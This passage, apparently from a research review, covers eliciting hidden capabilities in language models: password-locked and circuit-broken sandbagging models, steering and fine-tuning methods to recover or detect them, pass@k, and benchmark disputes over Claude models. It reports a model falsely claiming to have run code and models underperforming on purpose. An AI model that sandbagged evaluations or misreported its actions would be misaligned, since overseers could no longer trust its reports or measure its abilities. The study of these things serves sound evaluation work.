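| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning a small added set of weights | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
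| Training selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

Prompting did far better than ordinary fine-tuning on both plain locks. This seems to contradict the earlier advice, but the fine-tuning apparently used only four demonstrations, as in Niyigaba and colleagues' main experiment. Greenblatt and colleagues had needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. The results also varied widely between runs, and the 28.2% is an average over five runs with a standard deviation of 17 points.

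More demonstrations would probably have helped. In another of their experiments, an instruction in the prompt suppressed the ability of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Full fine-tuning on four demonstrations reached 63.6%, with a standard deviation of 19 points. With sixteen demonstrations, it reached 73.8%, and the standard deviation fell to 2 points.

On the circuit-broken, instruction-trained model, both prompting methods scored between 25% and 28%, about the same as guessing among four options. These locked models had learned to choose wrong answers, so they score below chance without the password. A method can therefore gain as much as 25 points just by stopping a model from avoiding the right answer, without recovering any knowledge.

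The study doesn't report the four models' scores with the password. Readers can therefore use the table to rank the methods, but not to work out what share of the hidden ability each one recovered. Measuring that share is the main reason for using a locked model.

### Methods that act on part of the model

The last row of the table shows a new method. An attention layer contains many attention heads, each of which moves a different kind of information between tokens. Niyigaba and colleagues recorded which heads' outputs rose and fell together across several hundred questions, and sorted the heads into groups. When a model was suppressing an ability, its heads had fewer strong connections within their groups. They picked out the heads that had lost the most strong connections.

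To find those heads, they needed the model's internal states both when its ability was suppressed and when it performed better. They got the second set by writing the first few words of a correct answer for the model, which recovers part of the ability. They didn't use the password because an evaluator who has it can type it in and doesn't need to find the heads.

The simplest version switches off the selected heads. Adding this to a prompting method raised the scores of the locked and circuit-broken models by less than 1.5 points at best. The stronger version trains a few new parameters on those heads and leaves the rest of the model fixed. On both plain locks, it scored well above ordinary fine-tuning, but the best prompts matched or beat it. On the circuit-broken, instruction-trained model, it scored 39.2%, the highest of any method.

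The selected-head method is probably most useful when an evaluator has very few demonstrations. With only four examples, training all of a model's weights can go wrong in more ways than training a few well-chosen parts. In the experiment on the 32-billion-weight Qwen model, the selected-head method was 7 points ahead of full fine-tuning with four demonstrations but 2 points behind with sixteen.

#### Setting a value instead of adding to it

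Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, dispute the finding that steering fails. They compare the average internal state with the password to the average without it. The difference between the two gives a direction v, which they scale to length 1. If h is the internal state, its position along this direction is h · v. Ordinary steering adds some amount of v to h. Le and colleagues instead remove the existing position and write in a chosen value t:

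h′ = h − (h · v) v + t v

They set t to the average position when the password is present.

In a small Qwen model, the average position was −28 without the password and 68 with it. As the researchers raised the position, accuracy stayed low until roughly 31, about 61% of the way along, and then jumped. Adding 40 to a typical locked state would bring it only to 12, and setting it to zero would also fall short, so the model would still answer badly. Someone who tried only these two changes would think steering had no effect.

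Setting the value at five selected layers recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on school science questions in eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%. Setting the value also recovered 99% and 94% on the two locked Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*, but only 44% on a locked version of Google's Gemma. So the earlier failure seems to have come largely from how the team steered the models.

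Le and colleagues built their own locked models for code. They recovered at least 92% of the gap on three models that specialise in programming, but only 39% on a general-purpose model.

These results depend on knowing the right value of t, which the researchers measured using the password. When they measured it on harmless questions and applied it to questions about dangerous biology and hacking, it recovered about 90% of the gap. Without the password, recovery fell to about 28%. A real evaluator would be in this position unless they had some other way to see the model perform well. A direction measured on a model that had been prompted to answer wrongly recovered about 0% of the gap in a password-locked model.

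The method failed on circuit-broken models that Le and colleagues built themselves. Setting the value made the models perform slightly worse than before, with an average recovery of −11%. Removing the weights that circuit-breaking had added brought back the ordinary lock, which showed that the ability was still there. The researchers attribute the failure to the model disrupting its internal state again at every step, including after any fixed correction.

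When Le and colleagues scored only the answer letter the model chose, the method seemed to recover 89% of the gap on the circuit-broken model released by the *Elicitation Game* team. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the recovery fell to 35%. A multiple-choice score can therefore make an elicitation method look much better than it is.

Fine-tuning also failed on the circuit-broken models that Le and colleagues had built, recovering at most 19%. This conflicts with *The Elicitation Game*, where fine-tuning worked, and with the 58.4% that Niyigaba and colleagues got on a circuit-broken base model. The models and the amount of fine-tuning differed, so these results show at most that some versions of circuit-breaking can survive some fine-tuning runs.

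#### Using the speed of learning as a test

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) use fine-tuning to detect hidden behaviours, such as approving of a user's flawed reasoning or leaving out an obvious danger. Any capable model could do these things if asked, so the aim is to detect whether a particular model already has the tendency, not whether it has the skill.

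The method trains a random fraction of LoRA weights, a small set of weights added to a model for fine-tuning, on examples of the behaviour. A model that already has the tendency should learn to show it openly with fewer adjustable weights. The measure is

R = score after training a fraction of the weights / score after training all of them

The researchers trained five pairs of models. In each pair, one model showed a bad behaviour only under a certain kind of standing instruction, and the other never did. The researchers couldn't tell the two models in a pair apart using ten prompting methods, with 100 answers from each model per method. They could tell them apart by training 5% of the weights, because the models with the hidden behaviour picked it up faster. When they trained too few weights, neither model learned anything, and when they trained all of them, both models learned the behaviour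 and the difference disappeared.

Full fine-tuning works best for recovering a hidden ability, but it is unsuitable for this task. The useful range was 3% to 25% of the weights, depending on the model and the behaviour, which is wider than "a few parameters" might suggest.

Kane and colleagues also tried the method on behaviours that nobody had planted. Another team's large search had found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that make it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. After training on 5% of the added weights, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours, in agreement with the search.

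An evaluator needs examples of a behaviour before using this method to test for it. Kane and colleagues haven't measured how often the method raises a false alarm or misses a behaviour, nor have they compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

### Are ordinary models easier or harder?

Evaluators usually miss an ordinary model's abilities by accident, whereas someone has deliberately trained a locked model not to show an ability. That training could make the ability either easier or harder to recover than one missed in an ordinary model.

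Hidden abilities are probably easier to recover in locked models, because the lock may be shallow. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) found that fine-tuning generally makes small, local changes and leaves most of a model's abilities in place. A little more training could quickly undo such changes.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether only shallow locks are easy to undo, using a model with 18 million weights trained to apply a sequence of simple functions to four digits. They locked some copies by fine-tuning them after they had learned the task, and trained others from the beginning on data that included the password. The second group needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, though the number was still small. This is some evidence that deeper locks are also easy to undo, but it comes from a tiny model and an artificial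 task.

Locking also probably makes the hidden ability unusually easy to recover, because the model has just trained on strong answers to the same kind of problem as the test. An ability that a model picked up from scattered pages on the internet may take many more examples to recover. For this reason, Greenblatt and colleagues consider their results less informative about abilities missed by accident. They also trained the weak answers to look like real attempts, which gave reinforcement learning some successes to build on. An ordinary model might never produce a success to reinforce. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) likewise warns that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that underperform for other reasons.

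On the other hand, ordinary models aren't trained to resist the evaluator, while a locked model was trained on thousands of examples that paired normal prompts with bad answers. The general models in the HELM study needed only an instruction to reason first, and a base model that puts its answers in the wrong format may need only an example of the right one. The model locked on exam questions had learned to ignore such examples in its prompt. Circuit-breaking goes further by scrambling a model's internal states whenever someone asks about programming, which ordinary training is unlikely to do.

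Which of these effects is larger probably depends on why the score is low. If the cause is a formatting problem or a refusal, a locked model is likely to be the harder case, so a method that works on it should also work on the ordinary model. The locked model is likely to be the easier case if the cause is a skill that the ordinary model has rarely used. Neither Greenblatt and colleagues nor Le and colleagues tested abilities that evaluators had missed by accident. The closest evidence is from Kane and colleagues, but it covers two ordinary models and concerns what they tend to do, not what they can do.

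Prompts failed to bring out an ability that the researchers knew the circuit-broken coding models had. This doesn't show how often such failures happen in practice, because the researchers chose how strong to make the locks.

Tests on locked models also cover only abilities that some short prompt would reveal, since the password is such a prompt. An ordinary model has no password to check against, and a higher score after fine-tuning may mean that the training taught the model something new.

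## Whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it

The hypothetical model that solved 30% of its tasks with an evaluator's first prompt and 70% after fine-tuning may have had the extra ability all along, or it may have learned it from the training examples. Either would produce the same scores. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out that an ability a model has but doesn't show can look the same as one it lacks, and that more training data can raise accuracy in both cases.

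A single fine-tuning run can both reveal abilities and teach new ones. The examples might reveal what the model could already do by stopping it from giving up early, and also teach it a few facts about computer networks. Researchers look for clues in how little training the gain required, whether it extends to tasks outside the training, and whether the model ever succeeds before fine-tuning when it gets many attempts.

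### How little training is enough

As with the password-locked models, a large gain from a few examples suggests that the model already had most of the ability. Donoway and colleagues turn this reasoning into a measurement in bits.

Before the model trains on an example, it gives the correct answer some probability p. The surprise of that answer is −log₂ p, which is 1 bit if p is 50% and 2 bits if p is 25%. Suppose the model trains on n examples, and ℓᵢ is the surprise of example i just before the model first trains on it. Let L be the average surprise on new examples once training is over. The excess description length is

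EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − nL

The last term subtracts the surprise that remains after training. The remainder measures how much the model learned from the examples that also helps with new ones. If the answers in the training data are random, the model has nothing to learn and EDL is zero on average.

Suppose two models answer questions with four options. Both start by guessing, at 2 bits per question, and end at 0.2 bits after 100 examples. One makes the whole improvement after the first example, while the other improves by the same small amount with each example:

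| | Improves at once | Improves gradually |
|---|---|---|
| EDL after 10 examples | 1.8 bits | 1.0 bits |
| EDL after 100 examples | 1.8 bits | 90.9 bits |
| EDL per example, after 10 | 0.18 bits | 0.10 bits |
| EDL per example, after 100 | 0.02 bits | 0.91 bits |

The two models start and finish at the same level, but the second took in about fifty times as much information. Donoway and colleagues expect EDL per example to fall steadily as the training set grows if the model already had the ability. If the model has to learn the ability, EDL per example may rise at first, because a model can only manage a task with many parts once it has seen most of them.

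They report both patterns in Llama and Qwen models with up to 14 billion weights. When they first taught a model a skill such as multiplication, a task that had shown the teaching pattern showed the revealing pattern instead, and the information needed fell by a factor of 10 to 100. *Bits That Count*, which uses the same measure, reports that a few bits from one example were often enough for a model that already had the ability to reach much of its best performance.

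One example can help a lot if the model is mainly unsure what the evaluator wants. "4", "2 × 2" and "a simple addition problem" are all possible replies to "What is 2 + 2?", and a single sample answer shows which kind to give. Even a yes-or-no answer can be informative if it is surprising. If 1,023 out of 1,024 equally likely rules predict "no" and the answer is "yes", only one rule is left, and an ideal learner has gained 10 bits of information.

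*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counts trained weights instead of bits. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and its fully fine-tuned version. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The relationship between the number of weights trained and the share of the gap recovered followed an S-shaped (logistic) curve across tasks, model sizes and model families.

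At 32 bits each, 100 weights take up 400 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of text, so they can hardly store a complex skill that the rest of the network lacks. The argument is weaker for the 95% figure, which involves 10,000 weights, because they take up as much space as a long article.

Formatting complicates both measures because a pretrained model can learn the answer format from very little training. A quick gain shows that the format was easy to fix, but the rest of the improvement may still require thousands of examples. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the tokens that contain the answer, so that learning the format doesn't obscure learning the task.

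A high EDL is also weak evidence of teaching, because EDL depends on the training method. A learning rate that is too low can make a model improve slowly even at something it can already do. Similarly, training well-chosen weights might close the gap with fewer weights than training randomly chosen ones. Donoway and colleagues have worked out their measure only for supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning.

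### Gains on tasks outside the training

If fine-tuning on history questions raises a model's chemistry score, the training can't have taught the model the chemistry. Greenblatt and colleagues saw this kind of transfer in their password-locked models, which they knew had the ability. In an ordinary model, though, the higher score may come from a general skill that the training taught.

For example, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared older and newer base models on two multiple-choice tests, ARC (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense). Evaluators often score these tests without showing the model the options. They compute how likely the model is to continue the question with each option and count the most likely one as its answer. With this method, models trained after November 2023 did not score significantly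 higher than older ones trained with the same amount of computation.

When the researchers listed the answer options and asked for the letter of the correct one, the newer models led by about 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Fine-tuning all the models on multiple-choice questions reduced both leads to about 1 point. The older models don't seem to have lacked the knowledge, because they had done as well as the newer ones when they didn't have to pick a letter. But some of them may never have learned to match an answer to its letter. The same training could therefore reveal scientific knowledge and teach a way of answering, so evaluators have to say which of the two their claim is about.

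If fine-tuning improves a model on one task but not on another, that doesn't prove fine-tuning taught the first ability either. The model may already have had both abilities and failed to show them for different reasons.

### Success within many attempts

An evaluator can also leave the model untrained and measure pass@k, its chance of at least one success in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

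pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a pass@64 of 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%.

In practice p is unknown. Evaluators generate n attempts at a problem, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and estimate

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all groups of k attempts that contain no correct one. With four attempts, one of them correct, there are six pairs. Three don't include the correct attempt, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%. Putting the observed rate of 25% into the first formula would give 44%, but this method's estimates are too low on average.

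Evaluators average the estimates over all the problems in a test, and the result depends on how the model's successes are spread across those problems. A model that scores 5% with one attempt might have a 5% chance of solving each problem, in which case its pass@64 is 96%. If it always solves the same 5% of problems and never solves the others, its pass@64 is still 5%.

#### Base models that catch up

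*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pass@k to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. The mathematics tests compared several Qwen base models and Llama 3.1 8B with versions that other teams had trained using rewards for correct answers. The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them on all six benchmarks when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

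An invented test with two problems shows how this can happen:

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, one attempt | 10% | 90% |
| Problem B, one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average, one attempt | 6% | 45% |
| Average, 128 attempts | 96% | 50% |

The training made success on problem A much more common, but the model stopped trying the approach that sometimes solved problem B. Yue and colleagues saw the same trade-off in one of their own training runs, where the one-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, the trained model solved almost no problems that the base model couldn't also solve. Programming problems and mathematics problems with images gave similar results, although most of the starting models in those tests had already received instruction training.

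Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning made the models better at finding solutions already within their range but did not give them new ones. Distillation, in which a model trains on reasoning written by a stronger model, gave a different result. A Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed well above its base model however many attempts the researchers allowed, so by this test distillation had taught it something.

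Yue and colleagues gave the base models no worked examples, which put them at a disadvantage when only one attempt counted. These models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical answers, but they usually produced a correct and readable one after enough attempts. Part of the trained models' lead on a single attempt may therefore have come from better formatting.

The conclusion applies to the training methods tested. In the arithmetic experiment in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, a model trained with correct rewards eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model, though base models usually need far more than 16 attempts to catch up. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that training on a planned sequence of problems can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

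#### Lucky answers

Critics can reply that a model with many attempts may guess the right answer by chance. Mathematics graders usually check only the final answer, and every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program guessing at random would have a 12% chance of being right at least once in 128 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024.

To check this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. They counted the problems for which at least one correct answer came with correct reasoning:

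| Test | Base or original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024 | 5 of 6, leaving out one unclear case | 4 of 6 |
| Mathematics with images | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

So guessing explains few of these successes. It is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a guessed program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests. The evidence is weakest for AIME, where the check covered only a handful of problems. The model could also have produced correct reasoning from memory if it saw the solution in training.

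It is harder to say how many attempts are reasonable. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with astronomically many attempts, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. They argue that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is practical to run. Whether a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has the ability still depends on the limit one chooses.

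How much a rare success matters also depends on whether someone can recognise it. A programmer with an automatic test can generate 1,000 programs and keep the one that works, but a patient who receives 1,000 different diagnoses isn't helped by the correct one without a way to tell which it is.

### Predicting which small training runs will work

Some very weak training may work so well because the model's pass@k was already high. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined several surprising claims, including reported gains from random rewards and from training on a single problem. They suspected that such methods work mainly when the model can already solve the tasks within a few attempts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and an instruction-trained Llama model on mathematics and logic puzzles, using different kinds of reward.

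The Qwen model's scores on some of the tests, in percent, were:

| Test | pass@k before training | Untrained | Random rewards | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | High | 40.8 | 57.5 | 71.0 |
| Operation puzzles | High | 27.2 | 53.6 | 82.4 |
| Counterfactual puzzles | High | 17.2 | 30.8 | 79.6 |
| SynLogic puzzles | Low | 1.5 | 10.2 | 42.6 |
| Logic puzzles | Low | 8.0 | 6.8 | 46.4 |
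| BBH (varied reasoning) | Low | 45.2 | 32.7 | 62.7 |

Correct rewards helped on every test, while random rewards mostly helped where pass@k was high before training. The SynLogic result is an exception, and the division between high and low looks rough in places. BBH counts as a poor match for the model, even though the untrained model solved a larger share of BBH than of MATH-500 in one attempt.

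The Operation puzzles are useful evidence about memorisation. Neither model could complete any of them word for word from the opening text, but random rewards still raised both models' scores. *Mirage or Method?* therefore rejects leaked test problems as the general explanation for these gains, contrary to *Reasoning or Memorization?*

The untrained model's MATH-500 score of 40.8% may be low because of a poor prompt. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that leaving out the chat template improved the same Qwen model's score by more than random rewards did here, and by nearly as much as correct rewards did.

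An evaluator could use pass@k to decide what to try next. If a model solves most of the tasks at least occasionally, a small training run has a good chance of making those successes reliable. If it almost never solves them, the evaluator will probably need good training data and accurate rewards, and any large gain is more likely to include teaching. The rise from 1.5% to 42.6% on SynLogic is more likely to reflect teaching than the MATH-500 result. Confirming this would require testing how many of the newly solved puzzles the untrained model can solve when given hundreds of attempts at each.

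### Training every model before comparing them

Evaluators who only want to know which of two models is better can avoid the question by giving both the same training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried this on 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion weights. Some developers had included question-and-answer material in the original training or chosen training data by its effect on benchmark scores. The researchers call this training on the test task. It gives some models more practice than others, though it doesn't involve leaked test questions and they don't consider it cheating.

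To separate practice from the size of the training run, they fitted

A = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θN

A is the model's accuracy, r is the score from guessing, and C is the amount of computation used in the original training. c sets the amount of computation below which models do no better than guessing, and α is how quickly they improve above it. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computation.

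They then fine-tuned every model on the same data: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for the MMLU exam questions, and about 600,000 worked mathematics problems for GSM8K. They also ran a check in which they created the difference themselves, by fine-tuning copies of the older models and comparing them with the originals. The differences, in percentage points, were:

| Comparison | MMLU | GSM8K |
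|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models, prompted only | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| Newer and older models, after the same fine-tuning | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fine-tuned copies and original older models | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same two groups, after further equal fine-tuning | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The differences that remain after equal fine-tuning are not statistically significant. The prompts used for the prompted scores already included five worked examples, so a few examples weren't enough to make up for the missing practice. The check supports the explanation, since extra practice produced a lead much like the one the newer models had, and giving the models equal practice removed that lead.

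Rankings also changed. On GSM8K, models moved by an average of 7.7 places out of 56, and one moved by 21. Before fine-tuning, Pythia models scored no better than guessing on either test, and the Qwen 1.5 family looked clearly better. After fine-tuning, both families improved with compute at about the same rate. An evaluator with only the prompted scores could have concluded that making Pythia larger would not help.

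Fine-tuning also revealed progress in smaller models. The older models first scored above guessing on MMLU at about 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations of original training. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, they did so at about 5.6 × 10²⁰, roughly 23 times less. Some abilities may therefore seem to appear suddenly in large models because smaller ones were tested without enough fine-tuning.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose replacing the prompted baseline in such comparisons with the score after equal and sufficient fine-tuning. In the earlier notation, the evaluator compares S(M, (p, f), T) across models, keeping the recipe f the same. One recipe could suit some models better than others, so the researchers varied the training settings and found that the choice of settings did not explain the result.

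Unlike prompting, the method requires permission to train every model, enough computing power to do it, and a large collection of relevant examples. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge that such data may be expensive or unavailable. For a task such as attacking a power grid, collecting 100,000 good examples would itself be dangerous.

Equal fine-tuning also doesn't show what any of the models could do beforehand. Hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems are far more than a model needs to learn an answer format, and they may well teach it some mathematics. Testing the models after this training therefore compares what they can become more fairly, but it describes the models people are using now less accurately.

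### When the difference matters

The difference between revealing an ability and teaching it matters for claims about a model as it stands. Suppose a company offers a model only through a chat window. Users can't fine-tune the model to add an ability it lacks, but any of them might find an awkward prompt that brings out an ability it already has. Success within many attempts is especially relevant here, because users can make many attempts too.

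Even when a small amount of fine-tuning improves performance, there may be no prompt that does the same. Changing a few weights can alter how a network combines its inputs in ways that a prompt can't, as happened with the small sorting models. An evaluator who gets a large gain from fine-tuning on ten examples has good reason to search harder for a prompt, but hasn't shown that users can already get the same performance.

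For someone who has a model's weights, whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it matters much less than the resources it takes. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* likewise treats what people could obtain from a model as a comparison of labour and skills. Revealing an ability will usually take fewer resources, as Donoway and colleagues argue, but teaching one can also take few when good examples are easy to find. A report on such a model should therefore state how many examples the training used, where they came from, and how much computing and expert time it took.

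## Disputes over the benchmark scores of Claude models

Published scores for Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, have several times changed by tens of points even though its weights had not. Someone then had to work out the cause of the first score, and the obvious explanation was sometimes wrong.

### Two early cases

In November 2023, Gregory Kamradt tested whether Claude 2.1 could find one sentence in a very long text. The model could take in 200,000 tokens, or about 500 pages. Kamradt took Paul Graham's essays about startups and added a sentence saying that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. He then asked the model for the most fun thing to do in San Francisco. Claude 2.1 scored 27%, often replying that the essays gave no definitive answer.

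Anthropic's *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1*, published that December, argues that the model could find the sentence but tended not to rely on it. Anthropic reran the test with one line added at the start of Claude's reply, "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:", and the score rose to 98%. Niyigaba and colleagues later tried the same technique on locked models.

Anthropic had trained Claude 2.1 not to answer from a document that doesn't support the answer, and it thinks this training also kept the model from using a sentence that was plainly out of place. As a check, Anthropic inserted a made-up holiday into a spending bill. The model's response mentioned the holiday but didn't confirm that it was real. Anthropic also asked about a sentence that Graham had actually written, and reports that with the original prompt the model answered correctly wherever the essay appeared.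 This is slightly puzzling, because Anthropic also says the added line improved results on this question to 90–95%.

The caution had benefits, since Claude 2.1 was three to four times less likely than Claude 2.0 to wrongly say that a document supported a claim. But the 27% score understated the model's ability to find the sentence by about 70 points.

The other early case began with Anthropic's 2024 announcement of Claude 3 Opus, which included these comparisons with GPT-4 (in percent):

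| Test | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 86.8 | 86.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 50.45 | 35.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 84.9 | 67 |
| MATH | 60.1 | 52.9 |

Anthropic had taken the GPT-4 figures from OpenAI's announcement a year earlier. A footnote in its report acknowledged that Microsoft researchers had claimed higher scores, perhaps because of better prompts. Lawrence Chan, in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), reports finding no special prompts for these tests in Microsoft's code. The researchers had simply used GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of the model.

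GPT-4 Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus on more than half of the tests with scores for both models, and was competitive on the rest. Chan considers Anthropic's choice of figures reasonable, and from his own use he still thought Claude 3 was slightly better than any GPT-4 model of the time.

Chan also found a comparison that was unfair to Claude. OpenAI announced an MMLU score of 88.7% for GPT-4o, 1.9 points above Claude 3 Opus, but it had let only GPT-4o reason before answering. With the method used for the other models, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, and its lead shrank to 0.4 points. MMLU has about 16,000 questions, so chance alone could produce a difference of about 0.7 points if the two scores are independent.

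### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, started a much bigger argument. The paper tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size, with 25 attempts at each size and up to 64,000 tokens per attempt for Claude.

One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Claude was nearly perfect with five disks (31 moves), but the models began to fail at around eight (255 moves), and accuracy collapsed to near zero beyond that.

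In another puzzle, River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Claude failed with only three pairs, a version that takes 11 moves to solve.

Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models hadn't developed a general ability to solve problems. They noted that as the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the models' accuracy collapsed, the models wrote less reasoning, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt didn't help.

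#### The objections

Lawsen (2025) replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that Lawsen says Claude Opus mostly wrote. The most damaging objection is that Shojaee and colleagues tested River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution, and counted them as failures. This invalidates the results for those puzzles, but not Claude's failure with three pairs, which is solvable.

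Lawsen also blamed limits on the length of the answer. At about 10 tokens per move, the list of moves takes roughly

10 × (2ⁿ − 1) tokens

Writing out the full list of moves takes about 2,550 tokens for eight disks, 41,000 for twelve and 82,000 for thirteen. A budget of 64,000 tokens is therefore too small for thirteen disks, but the models' accuracy collapsed at far fewer. The first version of Lawsen's comment put the limit at six or seven disks because it assumed that the models wrote out the whole list again at every step. Lawsen corrected this after readers pointed out that the models don't do that.

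The corrected comment argues that models choose to stop early, and cites one that said it was stopping to keep its answer from getting too long. Stopping early probably explains some failures, but not wrong moves. Shojaee and colleagues report that Claude's solutions first went wrong at around move 100 with ten disks and before move 50 with twelve.

A small, constant error rate could also look like a sudden collapse. If a model gets each move right with probability p, it completes m moves with probability pᵐ. If p is 99.73%, the model would solve the seven-disk puzzle 71% of the time, the eight-disk puzzle 50% of the time and the ten-disk puzzle only 6% of the time. But Claude's first mistake came earlier with twelve disks than with ten, which a constant error rate wouldn't explain, so Claude must have had some other difficulty with the larger puzzle.

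Finally, Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks. They did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen acknowledges running too few trials for firm statistics. Asking for a program changes the task as well as the prompt. Writing the program shows that a model knows the method, but Apple's experiment had already suggested that Claude's problem was carrying the method out.

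#### The later test

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objections on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To avoid long answers, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each new prompt from the position the model had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and began to struggle at four disks. The copies usually made legal moves but went back and forth without solving the puzzle.

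The researchers used only solvable River Crossing puzzles, and Gemini solved most of them, including one with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. That puzzle is easier than its size suggests, because two pairs can repeatedly cross and one pair can bring the boat back. Gemini had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where few sequences of moves work.

So Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles, but answer length doesn't fully explain the Tower of Hanoi results. Claude's River Crossing score is still unsettled, because neither Lawsen nor Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the solvable puzzles.

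### CORE-Bench and Claude Code

A change of scaffold made a much larger difference on CORE-Bench, which gives an agent the code and data from a published scientific paper. In the hardest version, the agent must install the necessary software, run the code and answer questions about the results. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) team at Princeton University used a standard scaffold called CORE-Agent to compare models on equal terms. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42.22% with it in November 2025, below the older Claude Opus 4.1's 51.11%.

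Researcher Nicholas Carlini then told the HAL team that Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code. The team spent three days checking his results and confirmed a score of 77.78%. After correcting the grading by hand, it announced 95% in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025).

Carlini also ran three other Claude models in Claude Code. The scores below, in percent, come from the team's *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, before any correction by hand:

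| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 42.2 | 77.8 | +35.6 | +17 to +54 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4 | 62.2 | +17.8 | −3 to +38 |
| Sonnet 4 | 33.3 | 46.7 | +13.3 | −7 to +33 |
| Opus 4.1 | 51.1 | 42.2 | −8.9 | −29 to +12 |

The intervals assume one run per agent and 45 tasks, since nearly all the scores on the leaderboard are multiples of 1/45. They are probably too wide, because every agent faced the same tasks. Even with intervals this wide, the gain for Opus 4.5 is clear, but the other three changes could be due to chance. Opus 4.1's best score with a larger reasoning budget was also 42.2%, nine points below its best with the ordinary budget.

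The choice of scaffold also reversed the ranking of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.1. Opus 4.5 scored 9 points lower than Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent but 36 points higher in Claude Code. Opus 4.5's run in Claude Code cost $87, compared with at least $153 for its runs that scored 42.2%.

#### The grading errors

The HAL team originally ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, to allow for ordinary variation between runs. When all three runs gave the same number, the interval shrank to that number, and the grader rejected answers with tiny rounding differences. Some questions also had more than one reasonable interpretation.

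These problems affected eight tasks. The team removed a ninth because the paper's dataset was no longer online. Opus 4.5 failed two of the remaining 44. Adding eight successes to the original 35 would leave only one failure, so the grader had presumably accepted one of the eight already. Nobody had noticed the errors when the team built the test, because the best agents then scored only about 20%. Some errors appeared only when a stronger agent solved a task by a correct method that the team hadn't expected.

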